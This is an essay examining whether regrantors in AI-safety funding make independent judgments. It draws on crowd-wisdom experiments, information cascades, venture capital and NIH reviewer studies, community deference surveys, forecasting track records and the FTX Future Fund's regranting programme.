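More diverse forecasts weren't more accurate. For forecasts of American economic output, a wider spread went with a larger crowd error, with correlations of 0.31 for the current quarter and 0.14 for a year ahead. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (Nobre and Fontanari, 2020) found no useful relationship between spread and crowd error in guesses about candies, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The same 139 students underestimated the length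 by 1.8% and the page count by 28%.

This doesn't refute the case for recruiting people who make different mistakes. Reia and Fontanari compared different forecasts, and hard ones produce both more disagreement and larger errors. A donor choosing regrantors needs to know whether a more varied group would do better on the same projects. Their results do show that a donor can't treat disagreement as a sign that a group is accurate. A crowd that is often less accurate than some of its members may still be the best choice if nobody knows beforehand which members those will be. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that combining judgments is almost always better than trying to pick the best judge, even when the judges are biased.

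### Information cascades

In Zurich and in Becker's experiment, people saw numerical estimates, from which they could learn a good deal about what others thought, but grantmakers often see only that someone has funded a project. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people in this position can end up ignoring what they know. In the resulting sequence, called an information cascade, people copy earlier choices, so later choices add little new information.

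Suppose five funders consider a project in turn. The project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each funder forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Each funder sees the earlier decisions but not the impressions behind them, and follows their own impression if the evidence is evenly balanced.

| Funder | Private impression | Decision | What later funders can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
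| 1 | Good | Fund | Funder 1's impression was good |
| 2 | Good | Fund | Funder 2's impression was good |
| 3 | Bad | Fund | Nothing |
| 4 | Bad | Fund | Nothing |
| 5 | Bad | Fund | Nothing |

Funder 2 would have declined after a bad impression, so their decision to fund shows that their impression was good. Funder 3 then has two good impressions and one bad one, and correctly concludes that the project is 70% likely to be good. But Funder 3 would have funded it whatever their private impression. Funder 4 can work this out, so they learn nothing from Funder 3's decision and are also left with two good impressions and one bad one. Funder 5 is in the same position, and a fiftieth funder would be too.

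All five back the project, although three privately thought it was bad. If they had pooled their impressions, they would have given it a 30% chance of being good.

With these numbers, a long sequence of funders settles on the wrong choice about 16% of the time. A majority vote among 13 funders who judged independently would be wrong 6% of the time. Frey and van de Rijt, in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, also conclude that influence makes a group's judgment worse when people decide one after another.

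A cascade can form only when people don't report their own impressions. If Funder 3 had written "I'm following the first two, but my own reading was negative", Funder 4 would have seen two good impressions and one bad one, and could have declined if their own was also bad. Published reasons therefore help only if writers separate what they found themselves from what they inferred from others.

### Writing estimates down first

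Lorenz and colleagues conclude that it is valuable to collect people's estimates before they influence each other. Becker's results suggest that people should still see one another's estimates afterwards, at least in a decentralised group. A fund can do both by recording private scores, then sharing them and letting people revise.

This is close to the Delphi method, which *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) describes. Participants answer private questionnaires, receive a summary of the group's answers or arguments, and answer again. The organiser then averages the final estimates. The paper cites a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which either kind of feedback improved accuracy. A fund that also kept the first scores could see how much of the final agreement existed before any discussion.

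*Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* reports that the averaged conclusions of several small discussion groups have outperformed large crowds of independent people, and that researchers have replicated this in several contexts. People in each group can correct one another, and an error that takes hold in one group doesn't spread to the others.

### From candies to grants

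The lost spread matters more for regrantors than it did in these experiments because, under the single-approval rule, the most enthusiastic person decides. If a fund averaged estimates instead, convergence would do no harm as long as the average stayed the same. If 13 regrantors' estimates followed a bell curve with the same spread as in Becker's decentralised groups, the highest would fall from about 1.6 units above the average to about 0.9. Fewer projects with a single passionate supporter would get money, and these would include neglected good projects as well as harmful ones.

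Lorenz and colleagues also left out much of what happens in a real community. Their experiment had no leaders, persuasion or group pressure, which could make people conform more, and no arguments, which could give people good reasons to change their minds.

The biggest obstacle to applying these experiments to regrantors is that every question had a known answer. Students in Zurich saw the correct figure right after their fifth estimate, and people who get this kind of feedback can learn when to trust themselves. The improvement Becker found depended on accurate people being less likely to change their estimates. Regrantors rarely get such clear feedback. Nobody can look up how much the Timaeus grant reduced the risk from AI, so a regrantor who keeps disagreeing with the others could be the best informed or just the most stubborn.

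## Venture investors and NIH reviewers who are close to those they fund

Venture capitalists and scientific funders may also wait years for results, but their results are easier to judge than a regrantor's. Economists can check whether a startup went public or whether other scientists cited a paper. They have used these outcomes to test whether social closeness harms funding decisions.

In venture capital, funders' ties to candidates and their ties to each other seem to have opposite effects. Hubinger had a tie to a candidate, Hoogland, whom he had mentored. Regrantors who share a chat server and go to the same dinners have ties to other funders.

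### Investors who are close to each other

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies. Usually one investor finds a company and invites investors from other firms to join. Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2012), in *The Cost of Friendship*, studied 3,510 venture capitalists who invested in 11,895 companies between 1975 and 2003. They looked up each person's education and earlier employers, and inferred ethnic background mainly from surnames.

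They treated a degree from a top university as a sign of ability, because investors who had one were more successful individually. They used "affinity" for other similarities, such as having attended the same college, having worked for the same company or belonging to the same ethnic minority.

Gompers and colleagues studied how investors chose partners by comparing 17,473 pairs who invested together for the first time with 50,000 pairs who could have done so but didn't. In each comparison pair, the unchosen partner had invested in the same industry at about the same time. An investment counted as a success only if the company went public, which happened for 21% of pairs. The percentages in the table are relative, so a 25% fall means a drop from 21% to about 16%.

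| What both investors had | Likelihood of investing together | Chance that the company went public |
|---|---|---|
| A degree from a top university | 8.5% higher | 11% higher than if only one had such a degree |
| The same undergraduate college | 42.5% higher | 22% lower |
| The same ethnic minority background | 22.8% higher | 25% lower |
| An earlier employer in common | 64% higher | 18% lower |

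Investors therefore preferred partners with whom they did worse. The pairing caused the harm, since having one investor from an ethnic minority made no difference to a pair's success. Pairs with more affinity also later invested together more often, while pairs with more ability did not.

Having attended the same business school made almost no difference to success. Gompers and colleagues suggest that affinity does the most harm when two people are likely to have known each other, but that doesn't obviously explain why college ties would do more harm than business-school ties.

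### Poor choices or poor work afterwards

Similar investors might do worse because they accept weaker companies. They may lower their standards because they enjoy working together, or find it easier to talk each other into a doubtful deal. Alternatively, they might choose equally good companies and then manage them badly. Venture capitalists often sit on a company's board, where they can replace the chief executive or change the strategy, and a board of like-minded people may not challenge a bad plan.

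To separate these explanations, Gompers and colleagues controlled for what investors could have known about each company when they invested: whether its founders had started a venture-backed company before, how developed it was, its financing round and how much press coverage it had. This removed only 17% of the penalty, but it should have removed most of it if similar investors had simply picked weaker companies. They attribute the other 83% mainly to poor decisions after the investment. They also found that the penalty was largest for companies that had looked most promising at the start.

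The 83% is a remainder, however, so it could include weaknesses that investors noticed but the researchers' measures missed. Gompers and colleagues tried to rule this out by predicting how similar two investors were from the similarity of their colleagues who had no part in the deal, and the penalty persisted. But they did not observe what boards decided, so they inferred bad management from how the companies turned out. The published version (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2016) keeps bad management as the explanation and adds that the harm was greatest in early-stage investments.

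Later work also links repeated partnerships between the same investors to worse results. *Does the same investment team create value?* (Buchner, Helbing and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1985 to 2017 and found that repeated partnerships made high returns less likely and stagnant ones more likely. *Getting Tired of Your Friends* (Du and Hellmann, 2019) found that deeper prior relationships were associated with worse performance, and that investors gradually withdrew from relationships that had become too deep.

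If Gompers and colleagues are right about the cause, regrantors should avoid much of the penalty, because they mainly choose projects and seldom help run them. The smaller part of the penalty, which comes from choosing worse companies, is more relevant to regrantors who co-fund a friend's pick.

### Investors who share a university with the founder

*Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing* (Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) examines a closer parallel to Hubinger's tie to Hoogland, using American deals from 2000 to 2020. In a third of the deals, an investor and a founder had attended the same university. Investors were about 10% more likely to back a startup if they shared a university with a founder, and they invested 18% more on average in those startups.

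These startups did better than others in the same investor's portfolio. They were 2.6 percentage points more likely to go public, compared with an average chance of about 6%. The larger investments may have helped, but Garfinkel and colleagues think the main reason is that investors had better information when they chose these startups. The startups did no worse if the investor who shared the founder's university left the firm after investing, so continued help from that person probably wasn't the cause.

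Two other results support this explanation. Sharing a university influenced investors' choices more when the investor and founder had attended at the same time, and when the university was less prestigious. Outsiders would have had less public evidence of the ability of a founder from a less prestigious university, so personal knowledge could add more. The same argument applies when a regrantor considers funding an unknown researcher they once mentored.

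Garfinkel and colleagues contrast their result with that of Gompers and colleagues. The studies cover mostly different years, so the type of tie may not be the only reason the results differ. But both results make sense if knowing a founder helps an investor choose and investors who are close to each other bring less variety to a board.

### Reviewers who work in the applicant's field

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, studied its main grants for individual projects, which then averaged $1.7 million each. Committees of scientists discuss the applications, and every member scores them. The NIH funds them almost strictly in order of average score until the money runs out.

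Li, an economist, studied what happens when a reviewer works on the same subject as an applicant. She starts from a model in which such a reviewer can judge an application's quality more precisely but also wants the subject to get money. Suppose the committee ought to fund applications with an expected quality above 70, and the reviewer recommends anything above 65. The committee hears the same recommendation for a 66 as for a 90. It should still follow the advice if the applications this reviewer recommends average more than 70, but ignore it if the reviewer's bias brings that average below 70.

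To test for both effects, Li assembled 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. She called an applicant and a reviewer related if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But scientists cite good researchers more often, so related applicants might win more grants simply because they deserve them.

Li got around this by comparing applicants considered at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members served for four years, while temporary members came when needed. The two groups had similar records as scientists, and many people served in both roles at different times. But permanent members had more influence, partly because they wrote the first assessments of far more applications.

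She also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these grants usually have substantial results already, so many publish the work even if the NIH turns them down. Li searched for papers on the same topic that each applicant published within a year of the meeting, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted their later citations. In simplified form, she then estimated

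chance of funding = a + b × related + c × quality + d × (related × quality)

*Related* increases with the number of permanent members an applicant has ties to. If b is positive, related applicants have an advantage that their quality doesn't explain, which Li treats as bias. If d is positive, committees respond more strongly to quality when an applicant is related, which she treats as expertise.

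Each additional related permanent member on an NIH committee raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. About 0.5 points of this was bias, equivalent to the gain from a proposal a quarter of a standard deviation better. But committees also judged related applicants more accurately. For every 100 additional citations the work later received, the chance of funding rose by about 1.1 points if the applicant was related to a permanent member and by 0.7 points otherwise.

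### What would happen without the ties

Li then calculated which applications each committee would have funded if it had treated related applicants as strangers. About 2.7% of decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. The reviewers' knowledge therefore helped slightly more than their bias hurt. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes cautiously that the benefits of this knowledge "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

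The differences between committees were much larger. In the median committee, an application one standard deviation better than another had a 6.3% higher chance of funding. Ignoring the ties would have lowered this only to 4.7%. In the best quarter of committees, the advantage was at least 13.3%. In the worst quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to be funded, though some of those committees may have had other aims, such as helping new researchers.

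Average citations also don't measure all the harm bias can do. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warns that a field resembling an "old boys club" may discourage newcomers from entering. Garfinkel and colleagues raise a similar concern about venture capital. Deals in which an investor and a founder had attended the same university were more than twice as common when the founders came from universities that favour the children of alumni. Even if investors use their connections only to get better information, people without them have a harder time being noticed.

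### Evidence that closeness can make reviewers stricter

Other studies differ on whether reviewers favour work in their own field. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites research in which reviewers favoured applicants from their own field, as Li found. But in a grant competition that Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues set up with anonymised proposals, evaluators who knew more about a proposal's subject gave it lower scores.

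Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, suggest that experts may notice different information than other reviewers do, such as more of a proposal's weaknesses. They also point out that professional and social networks may affect scores when reviewers know whose work they are reading. That effect could explain the disagreement, since NIH reviewers in Li's study knew the applicants' names. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) likewise separates evidence that reviewers can be stricter about topics near their own from evidence that they may be kinder to people they know.

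Li's study can't show how much kinder reviewers are to applicants they know well, because NIH rules already barred reviewers from discussing or voting on applications from their co-authors, advisers, students and colleagues. She measured how closely the remaining reviewers' work was related to the applicants'. Under the NIH's rules, Hubinger would probably have had to leave the room while the committee discussed Hoogland's proposal.

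### Comparing the results

The table uses shared colleges and universities for both venture capital studies, so that the ties are as similar as possible.

| Study | Who was close to whom | Effect on funding | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompers and colleagues | Two investors from the same college | 42.5% more likely to invest together | Company 22% less likely to go public |
| Garfinkel and colleagues | An investor and a founder from the same university | About 10% more likely to invest | Startup over 40% more likely to go public |
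| Li | A reviewer who had cited the applicant | 3.1% more likely to fund, for each additional permanent member | 2% to 3% more citations than if committees had ignored the ties |

Closeness to a candidate improved results in both studies that examined it, even though Li also found favouritism. This supports Manifund's claim that regrantors can make good use of what they know about people. But regrantors may not gain as much as Li's reviewers or Garfinkel's investors did, because the balance between knowledge and favouritism depends on how funders make decisions.

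At the NIH, about 30 people attended each meeting, and an application's final score was an average. One member's favouritism could move it only a little, and colleagues who heard the arguments could discount them. When a regrantor decides alone, their knowledge and favouritism both have their full effect. Li's small estimate of bias is therefore a poor guide to how much a single regrantor might favour a friend. A donor who suspects favouritism can cut the regrantor's next budget, but only after the money has gone out.

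Venture capitalists and regrantors also have different incentives. Venture capitalists share in the profits of a successful investment, so they have a reason to turn down a friend's weak idea, yet those in the study by Gompers and colleagues still chose partners similar to themselves. A regrantor who gives away someone else's money risks mainly their own reputation, which is a weak check if the people who judge the grant belong to the same circle.

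### Outcomes that share the funders' errors

A regrantor also can't judge a grant by whether it leads to a stock market listing. Some AI safety grants lead to papers whose citations could be counted, but citations take time. And if a whole field overrates a line of research, its reviewers will fund that research and its other members will cite it, so the shared error will look like good judgment. Li recognises this problem and reduces it by comparing applicants with the same number of related reviewers, but her method can't reveal a mistake that the whole field makes. Investors who buy a company's shares can also be wrong together, but they have money at stake and needn't belong to the circle that first funded it.

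In AI safety, the regrantors, the grantees and most readers of the funded research may come from the same few thousand people. If so, a project's citation count would partly measure its popularity with the people who chose it.

None of these studies measures the error correlation ρ between funders. But *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* cites studies in which reviewers' scores for the same proposal showed no agreement. Reviewers who agree that little can't have strongly correlated errors, so working in the same profession doesn't automatically produce such errors. The paper also cites studies that found only a weak link or none between reviewers' rankings and later citations, so independent reviewers can still judge poorly.

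Inside knowledge can make a group of regrantors more independent if they have different contacts. Garfinkel and colleagues found that after a partner left a venture capital firm, the firm became much less likely to invest in startups from that partner's university for at least three years. The remaining partners apparently couldn't replace the departed partner's knowledge and relationships. A fund that recruits regrantors with different contacts can therefore expect each to bring candidates and information that the others lack. Regrantors who all know the same people may also favour the same friends.

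The NIH compromised by excluding reviewers with close personal ties to applicants while keeping those who knew the subject. A regranting programme that copied this rule would lose some of its best information, since what Hubinger knew about Hoogland came from working with him. It could instead ask the regrantor to write down what they know and let someone without a tie to the candidate decide. That would take longer, and the second person would have to be willing to say no to a colleague.

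## Whom people in AI safety defer to

Regrantors who know the same candidates may also take their opinions from the same thinkers. The best evidence on this comes from two surveys of the wider AI safety community. In 2022, forum users reported whose AI forecasts they relied on, and in 2026, invited leaders of the field reported their own beliefs.

### A survey of forum users in 2022

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a survey about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will become capable enough to transform the world. Each respondent named the three people or sources they deferred to most, in order, and could include themselves.

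The two most common answers were respondents' own judgment and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. The next four were Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Each of them was named at least twice as often as anyone further down the list. When the organisers weighted first choices more than third choices, the order changed slightly but the overall pattern didn't.

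Some of these people reason from similar assumptions, so the organisers also grouped them. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's main report in an "Open Philanthropy" cluster. They put Yudkowsky and MIRI in another and left Kokotajlo on his own. A regrantor who got their timelines from researchers at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is badly placed to correct the organisation's blind spots about timelines.

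The survey's author was still surprised by how many different people respondents named, and by how many respondents named themselves. He suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to the popular ones, in which case there was more deference than the answers showed. He also thought people might like to say they have a view of their own. One respondent later admitted that what they had called their own view was partly confusion and partly beliefs picked up from the people around them, and that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced them more than they wanted.

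Variety among the people at the top does help. In Karge's model, 13 people who each copy a single leader half the time are worth 3.3 independent judges. If they choose among several leaders who judge independently, two people's judgments are linked only when both copy the same leader. Where π is the probability of copying anyone and w₁, w₂ and so on are the leaders' shares of the copying, the correlation becomes

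ρ = π²(w₁² + w₂² + …)

Suppose there are five leaders, one of them twice as popular as each of the others, which is roughly how Cotra compared with the next four. The most popular leader then gets one third of the copying, and the others get one sixth each. If people still copy half the time, ρ is 0.056 and the 13 people are equivalent to 7.8 independent judges. But if the most popular leader and two of the others always agree, they count as one leader with two thirds of the copying. ρ then rises to 0.125, and the group is equivalent to 5.2 independent judges. The three people in the Open Philanthropy cluster didn't always agree, so the second calculation exaggerates the effect of clustering.

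Nobody can put a measured value of π into the formula, because the organisers didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to the people they named. Anyone who saw the announcement could take part, so the 91 respondents may not be typical even of forum users. They may also have differed in what they counted as deferring rather than judging for themselves. Their answers were about dates, and someone who accepts Cotra's date can still assess a grant proposal independently, although the date will affect which proposals look worthwhile. For example, a funder who expects transformative AI in five years has little reason to pay for a six-year doctorate.

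### A survey of invited leaders in 2026

The second survey took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small event the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in existential risk work. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy and do them better and more cheaply than people.

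| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14% to 50% | 5% to 95% |
| Year by which AGI is 50% likely | 2033 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |

The leaders disagreed widely about how dangerous AI is, but half of them expected AGI to arrive within the same period of about five years. Some of the disagreement about danger arose because respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently.

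Respondents also said where the field should put more or less of its resources. They agreed most clearly on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on it. They leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. That lean came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more. Beliefs about timelines seem to be correlated with beliefs about what to fund, though the survey can't show that one causes the other.

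A critic objected to how the organisers had obtained this agreement. They had invited people partly because they already shared a cluster of ideas, and suggested that they read memos by some of the cluster's most central members. Then they polled the guests and described the result as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the cluster makes up about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

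One of the organisers replied that an event about existential risk should select people who are concerned about it. The organisers had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. The organiser also thought the results mainly showed a wide range of views.

This answers only part of the objection. Several popular memos argued for more work on AI-enabled takeover, the subject on which respondents agreed most. The guests voted for those memos, but we can't tell from their votes whether they already held that view before reading them. The organisers could find out by comparing early answers with late ones. Another commenter pointed out that the reply about invitations was also incomplete, because several groups worry about existential risk without belonging to the cluster, including campaigners for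 a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. The commenter listed five such groups, and an attendee thought about half of them were decently represented.

People who think AGI is far away are also less likely to become leaders in AI safety. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the middle half of estimates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The survey question set a higher bar, and AI has advanced quickly since, but the summit's guests were evidently a much narrower group. As in Becker's experiment, close agreement can make a group look more accurate than it is.

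### Selecting people for their values

Manifund prefers regrantors who share its values. They could still make different predictions, but Carla Cremer argues in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* that selecting people for shared values tends to make them think alike too.

She argues that people who want the most good from each dollar prefer to work with people who share their aims, because they spend less time arguing about what to aim for. They hire and fund one another, and read the same blogs. People who feel out of place leave or never join. The remaining members come to share assumptions that have little to do with their aims, for instance that technology can fix most social problems, and may not realise that these are assumptions. An outsider's criticism then has no effect unless a member finds it plausible enough to spend time on, and fewer and fewer members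 would. Leaders keep choosing grantees who think like them, and hear little criticism from the people below them.

Cremer based most of this on her own experience of effective altruism between 2015 and 2020, and asked for better data. Her data were about ethics. In 2019, 81% of surveyed effective altruists leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results, compared with 23% of philosophers. She conceded that the effective altruists may be correct. Consequentialism also attracts people to a movement about doing the most good, so this figure is weak evidence about whether members would make the same mistake in assessing a research proposal.

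About ten anonymous members made a broader case in *Doing EA Better*, posted after FTX collapsed. They claim that "value-aligned" has come to mean accepting a whole package of views, including views on method, such as dividing threats to humanity into separate risks and estimating a probability for each. They say members welcome shallow criticism, such as a proposal to rate some project 12% higher, but deep criticism of the package or of a prominent person can lose the critic future grants, because a few closely connected funders pay for most of the work. They also found that the grantmakers seemed to have very similar backgrounds and opinions.

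Their best example is an essay entered in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. It warned about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires like Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The author used a pseudonym to protect their career, and the essay won nothing. The example is striking, but they chose it in hindsight, and nobody has counted how many equally confident warnings in such contests turned out to be wrong.

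The contributors also say they each reached most of their criticisms independently. But they all belonged to the same movement, so by their own argument their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### In defence of deference

Members who replied to complaints like these questioned whether effective altruists defer unusually often. One had also spent time among graduate students and law students, and suspected that those groups defer about as much but mention it less. Effective altruists expect one another to give reasons, so they say when their reason is someone else's opinion. In other groups, people say "I think X" and may not know where they got the idea. If that is right, the community's deference looks worse than other people's partly because it is easier to see, and a listener who knows that an opinion is borrowed can allow for that.

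Others answered that the relevant comparison is with the community's own standards. They added that the community works on questions about philosophy and the distant future, where a supposed expert may know little more than a clever student.

People also defer because nobody has time to investigate everything. For most questions, somebody else knows more, and deferring to them is quicker and more accurate than starting from scratch. One forum user argued that many effective altruists defer too little, since people generally give their own opinions too much weight.

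How far someone should move towards a colleague's view depends on where the colleague got it. Suppose two regrantors both start with odds of 1 to 6 that a line of research will work. They study different evidence, after which the first puts the odds at 2 to 1 and the second at 1 to 2. The second regrantor's evidence tripled his odds, and the first hasn't seen it, so she should triple her own odds, to 6 to 1, even though he is more doubtful than she is. But if he had studied nothing and had moved only because he heard that she was enthusiastic, she should stay at 2 to 1.

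She can't distinguish these cases if she knows only his final odds. Long chains of deference make it even harder to tell where a view came from. They also delay corrections, because people at the end of the chain may keep repeating a view after the person who started it has changed their mind.

Another defence of deference is that people who decide where money goes should use the best available opinions, even someone else's, while people searching for new ideas should try not to believe what everyone else believes. Regrantors do both jobs. A foundation that defers to the best-informed person on each subject may do very well. But if twenty regrantors all do this, they will reach similar conclusions, and it would have been easier for the donor to ask those people directly.

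People in AI safety argue all the time, which is the easiest reply to the charge of conformity. In the 2026 survey, their estimates of existential risk ranged from 5% to 95%, and the two forecasters who had most influenced the candid respondent in 2022 had forecasts more than a decade apart. People who follow leaders this divided won't all make the same mistake on these questions, but they might on questions where their leaders agree, which members rarely debate.

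### How training, funding and publishing reinforce one another

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety researchers came to work largely outside universities. Until recently, most academics considered the risk of extinction from AI a fringe concern, and peer review is slow. So safety researchers built their own system for training newcomers, paying them and publishing their results.

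Each part of this system depends on the others. MATS and similar programmes train new researchers with money from a small circle of donors, most of whom have strong ties to effective altruism. Researchers then post their findings on LessWrong or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where they need the trust of existing members to join, even if they work on AI alignment professionally. Organisations hire people they have met through this process. Alex Altair, who recently assessed applicants for a new research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

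Signals that look separate to a regrantor may have a common source. A candidate might have a place on a training programme, a well-received forum post and an earlier grant. If the programme's mentors also read the forum and the earlier funder relied on a mentor's recommendation, all three could mostly reflect one person's good opinion.

The article's main example of an idea that may have spread this way is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers by examining their internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in it misguided and blames the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to the subject reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. Google DeepMind has pulled back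 from some of its work in the area.

None of this proves that grantmakers were wrong to fund it. The subject may be popular because it is promising, and one laboratory's change of plan is weak evidence about a whole field. But Hoogland proposed related interpretability research to Manifund, so if the field did overrate the subject, his four backers probably did too.

The closed system has advantages. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Forum discussions are often detailed and quick. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, concludes that the field still needs scrutiny from outsiders.

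### Checking the shared view against events

A close community can agree because its members know something that outsiders don't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may convince people, or people who already find the danger plausible may be more likely to learn them. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the community's beliefs with what later happened.

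From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting political and economic events. The rest were domain experts, 42% of whom had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, against 0.38% for the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely changed either group's views. Contact made the Zurich students converge within minutes, but it doesn't always have that effect.

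By mid-2025, the answers to 38 shorter-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
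| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on every question, but the experts were closer each time. The four results aren't independent evidence, because they all depended on how fast language models improved in the same three years, and someone who misjudged that would have got all four wrong. The ratios between the two columns multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI, but multiplying them assumes independence, so the true figure is probably much nearer the twofold to fourfold ratio that a single question gives.

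The experts' advantage was also limited to AI. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Accuracy was not associated with any particular view about long-term risks in either group. The results make the experts more credible about the pace of AI but do not show that they are right about extinction.

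An earlier experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had similar results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

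Cotra also underestimated how fast AI would advance. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her report with foreseeing the current boom and getting most of its assumptions right, but says that its central forecast of AGI around the 2050s no longer seems plausible. By 2022 she had moved that forecast to 2040. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts of AI's software skills at the end of the year already looked much too conservative, with ten months left. People who deferred to her in 2022 would probably have done better than those who trusted the superforecasters, but they would still have underestimated the pace of AI progress.

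A newer study, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, collected forecasts from 421 people of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most were recruited through an AI newsletter and its social media posts, and many held views common in AI safety. Half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Their benchmark forecasts were good. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about one of the five benchmarks and clearly too pessimistic about two, computer use and cybersecurity.

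Some forecasters' explanations show how a shared argument can produce a shared error. Many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on cybersecurity tests because these would attract scrutiny, but the companies reported them. Similar reasoning seems to have contributed to a second error, when forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological and chemical risk from its models to "high".

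They were worst at predicting how the world outside the laboratories would respond. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. A regrantor with the same expectation might have paid for campaigns that relied on public alarm, and other regrantors from the same circle would have had little reason to object.

The forecasters also predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning revenue at a rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey form, which gave everyone the same outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, but even with that figure, the faster growth that many forecasters assumed would have brought revenue to only $19.2 billion. Cotra, who finished third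 out of the 421 forecasters, predicted about $17 billion, so people who deferred to her on this question would have been about as wrong as people who didn't.

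## The FTX Future Fund's hundred regrantors, 2022

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund let more than 100 people make grants with Sam Bankman-Fried's money on their own judgment, an arrangement called regranting. Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had promised to give away his entire fortune, which at one point reached an estimated $22 billion. The fund paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. Its staff wanted to try bold experiments in how to give money away that year, and regranting became the one they liked best.

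### How the programme worked

Staff began with a pilot of about 20 people in late February and expanded it in early April to more than 100 regrantors. Budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more of them near the lower end, according to an update that summer (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Staff set aside over $100 million for a trial lasting until about October. More than 50 other people, called grant recommenders, had no budgets but could send in suggestions, and staff gave these some deference.

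Some regrantors came from the staff's existing networks. Others applied, and the FTX Future Fund asked each applicant to recommend at least one grant, so staff could see a sample of an applicant's judgment before trusting them with a budget. This would have helped staff find people with ideas they had missed, which was their stated aim, but it also let them pick people whose judgment matched their own. Staff partly randomised who took part and in which role, to compare versions of the programme and to limit resentment over who got a budget.

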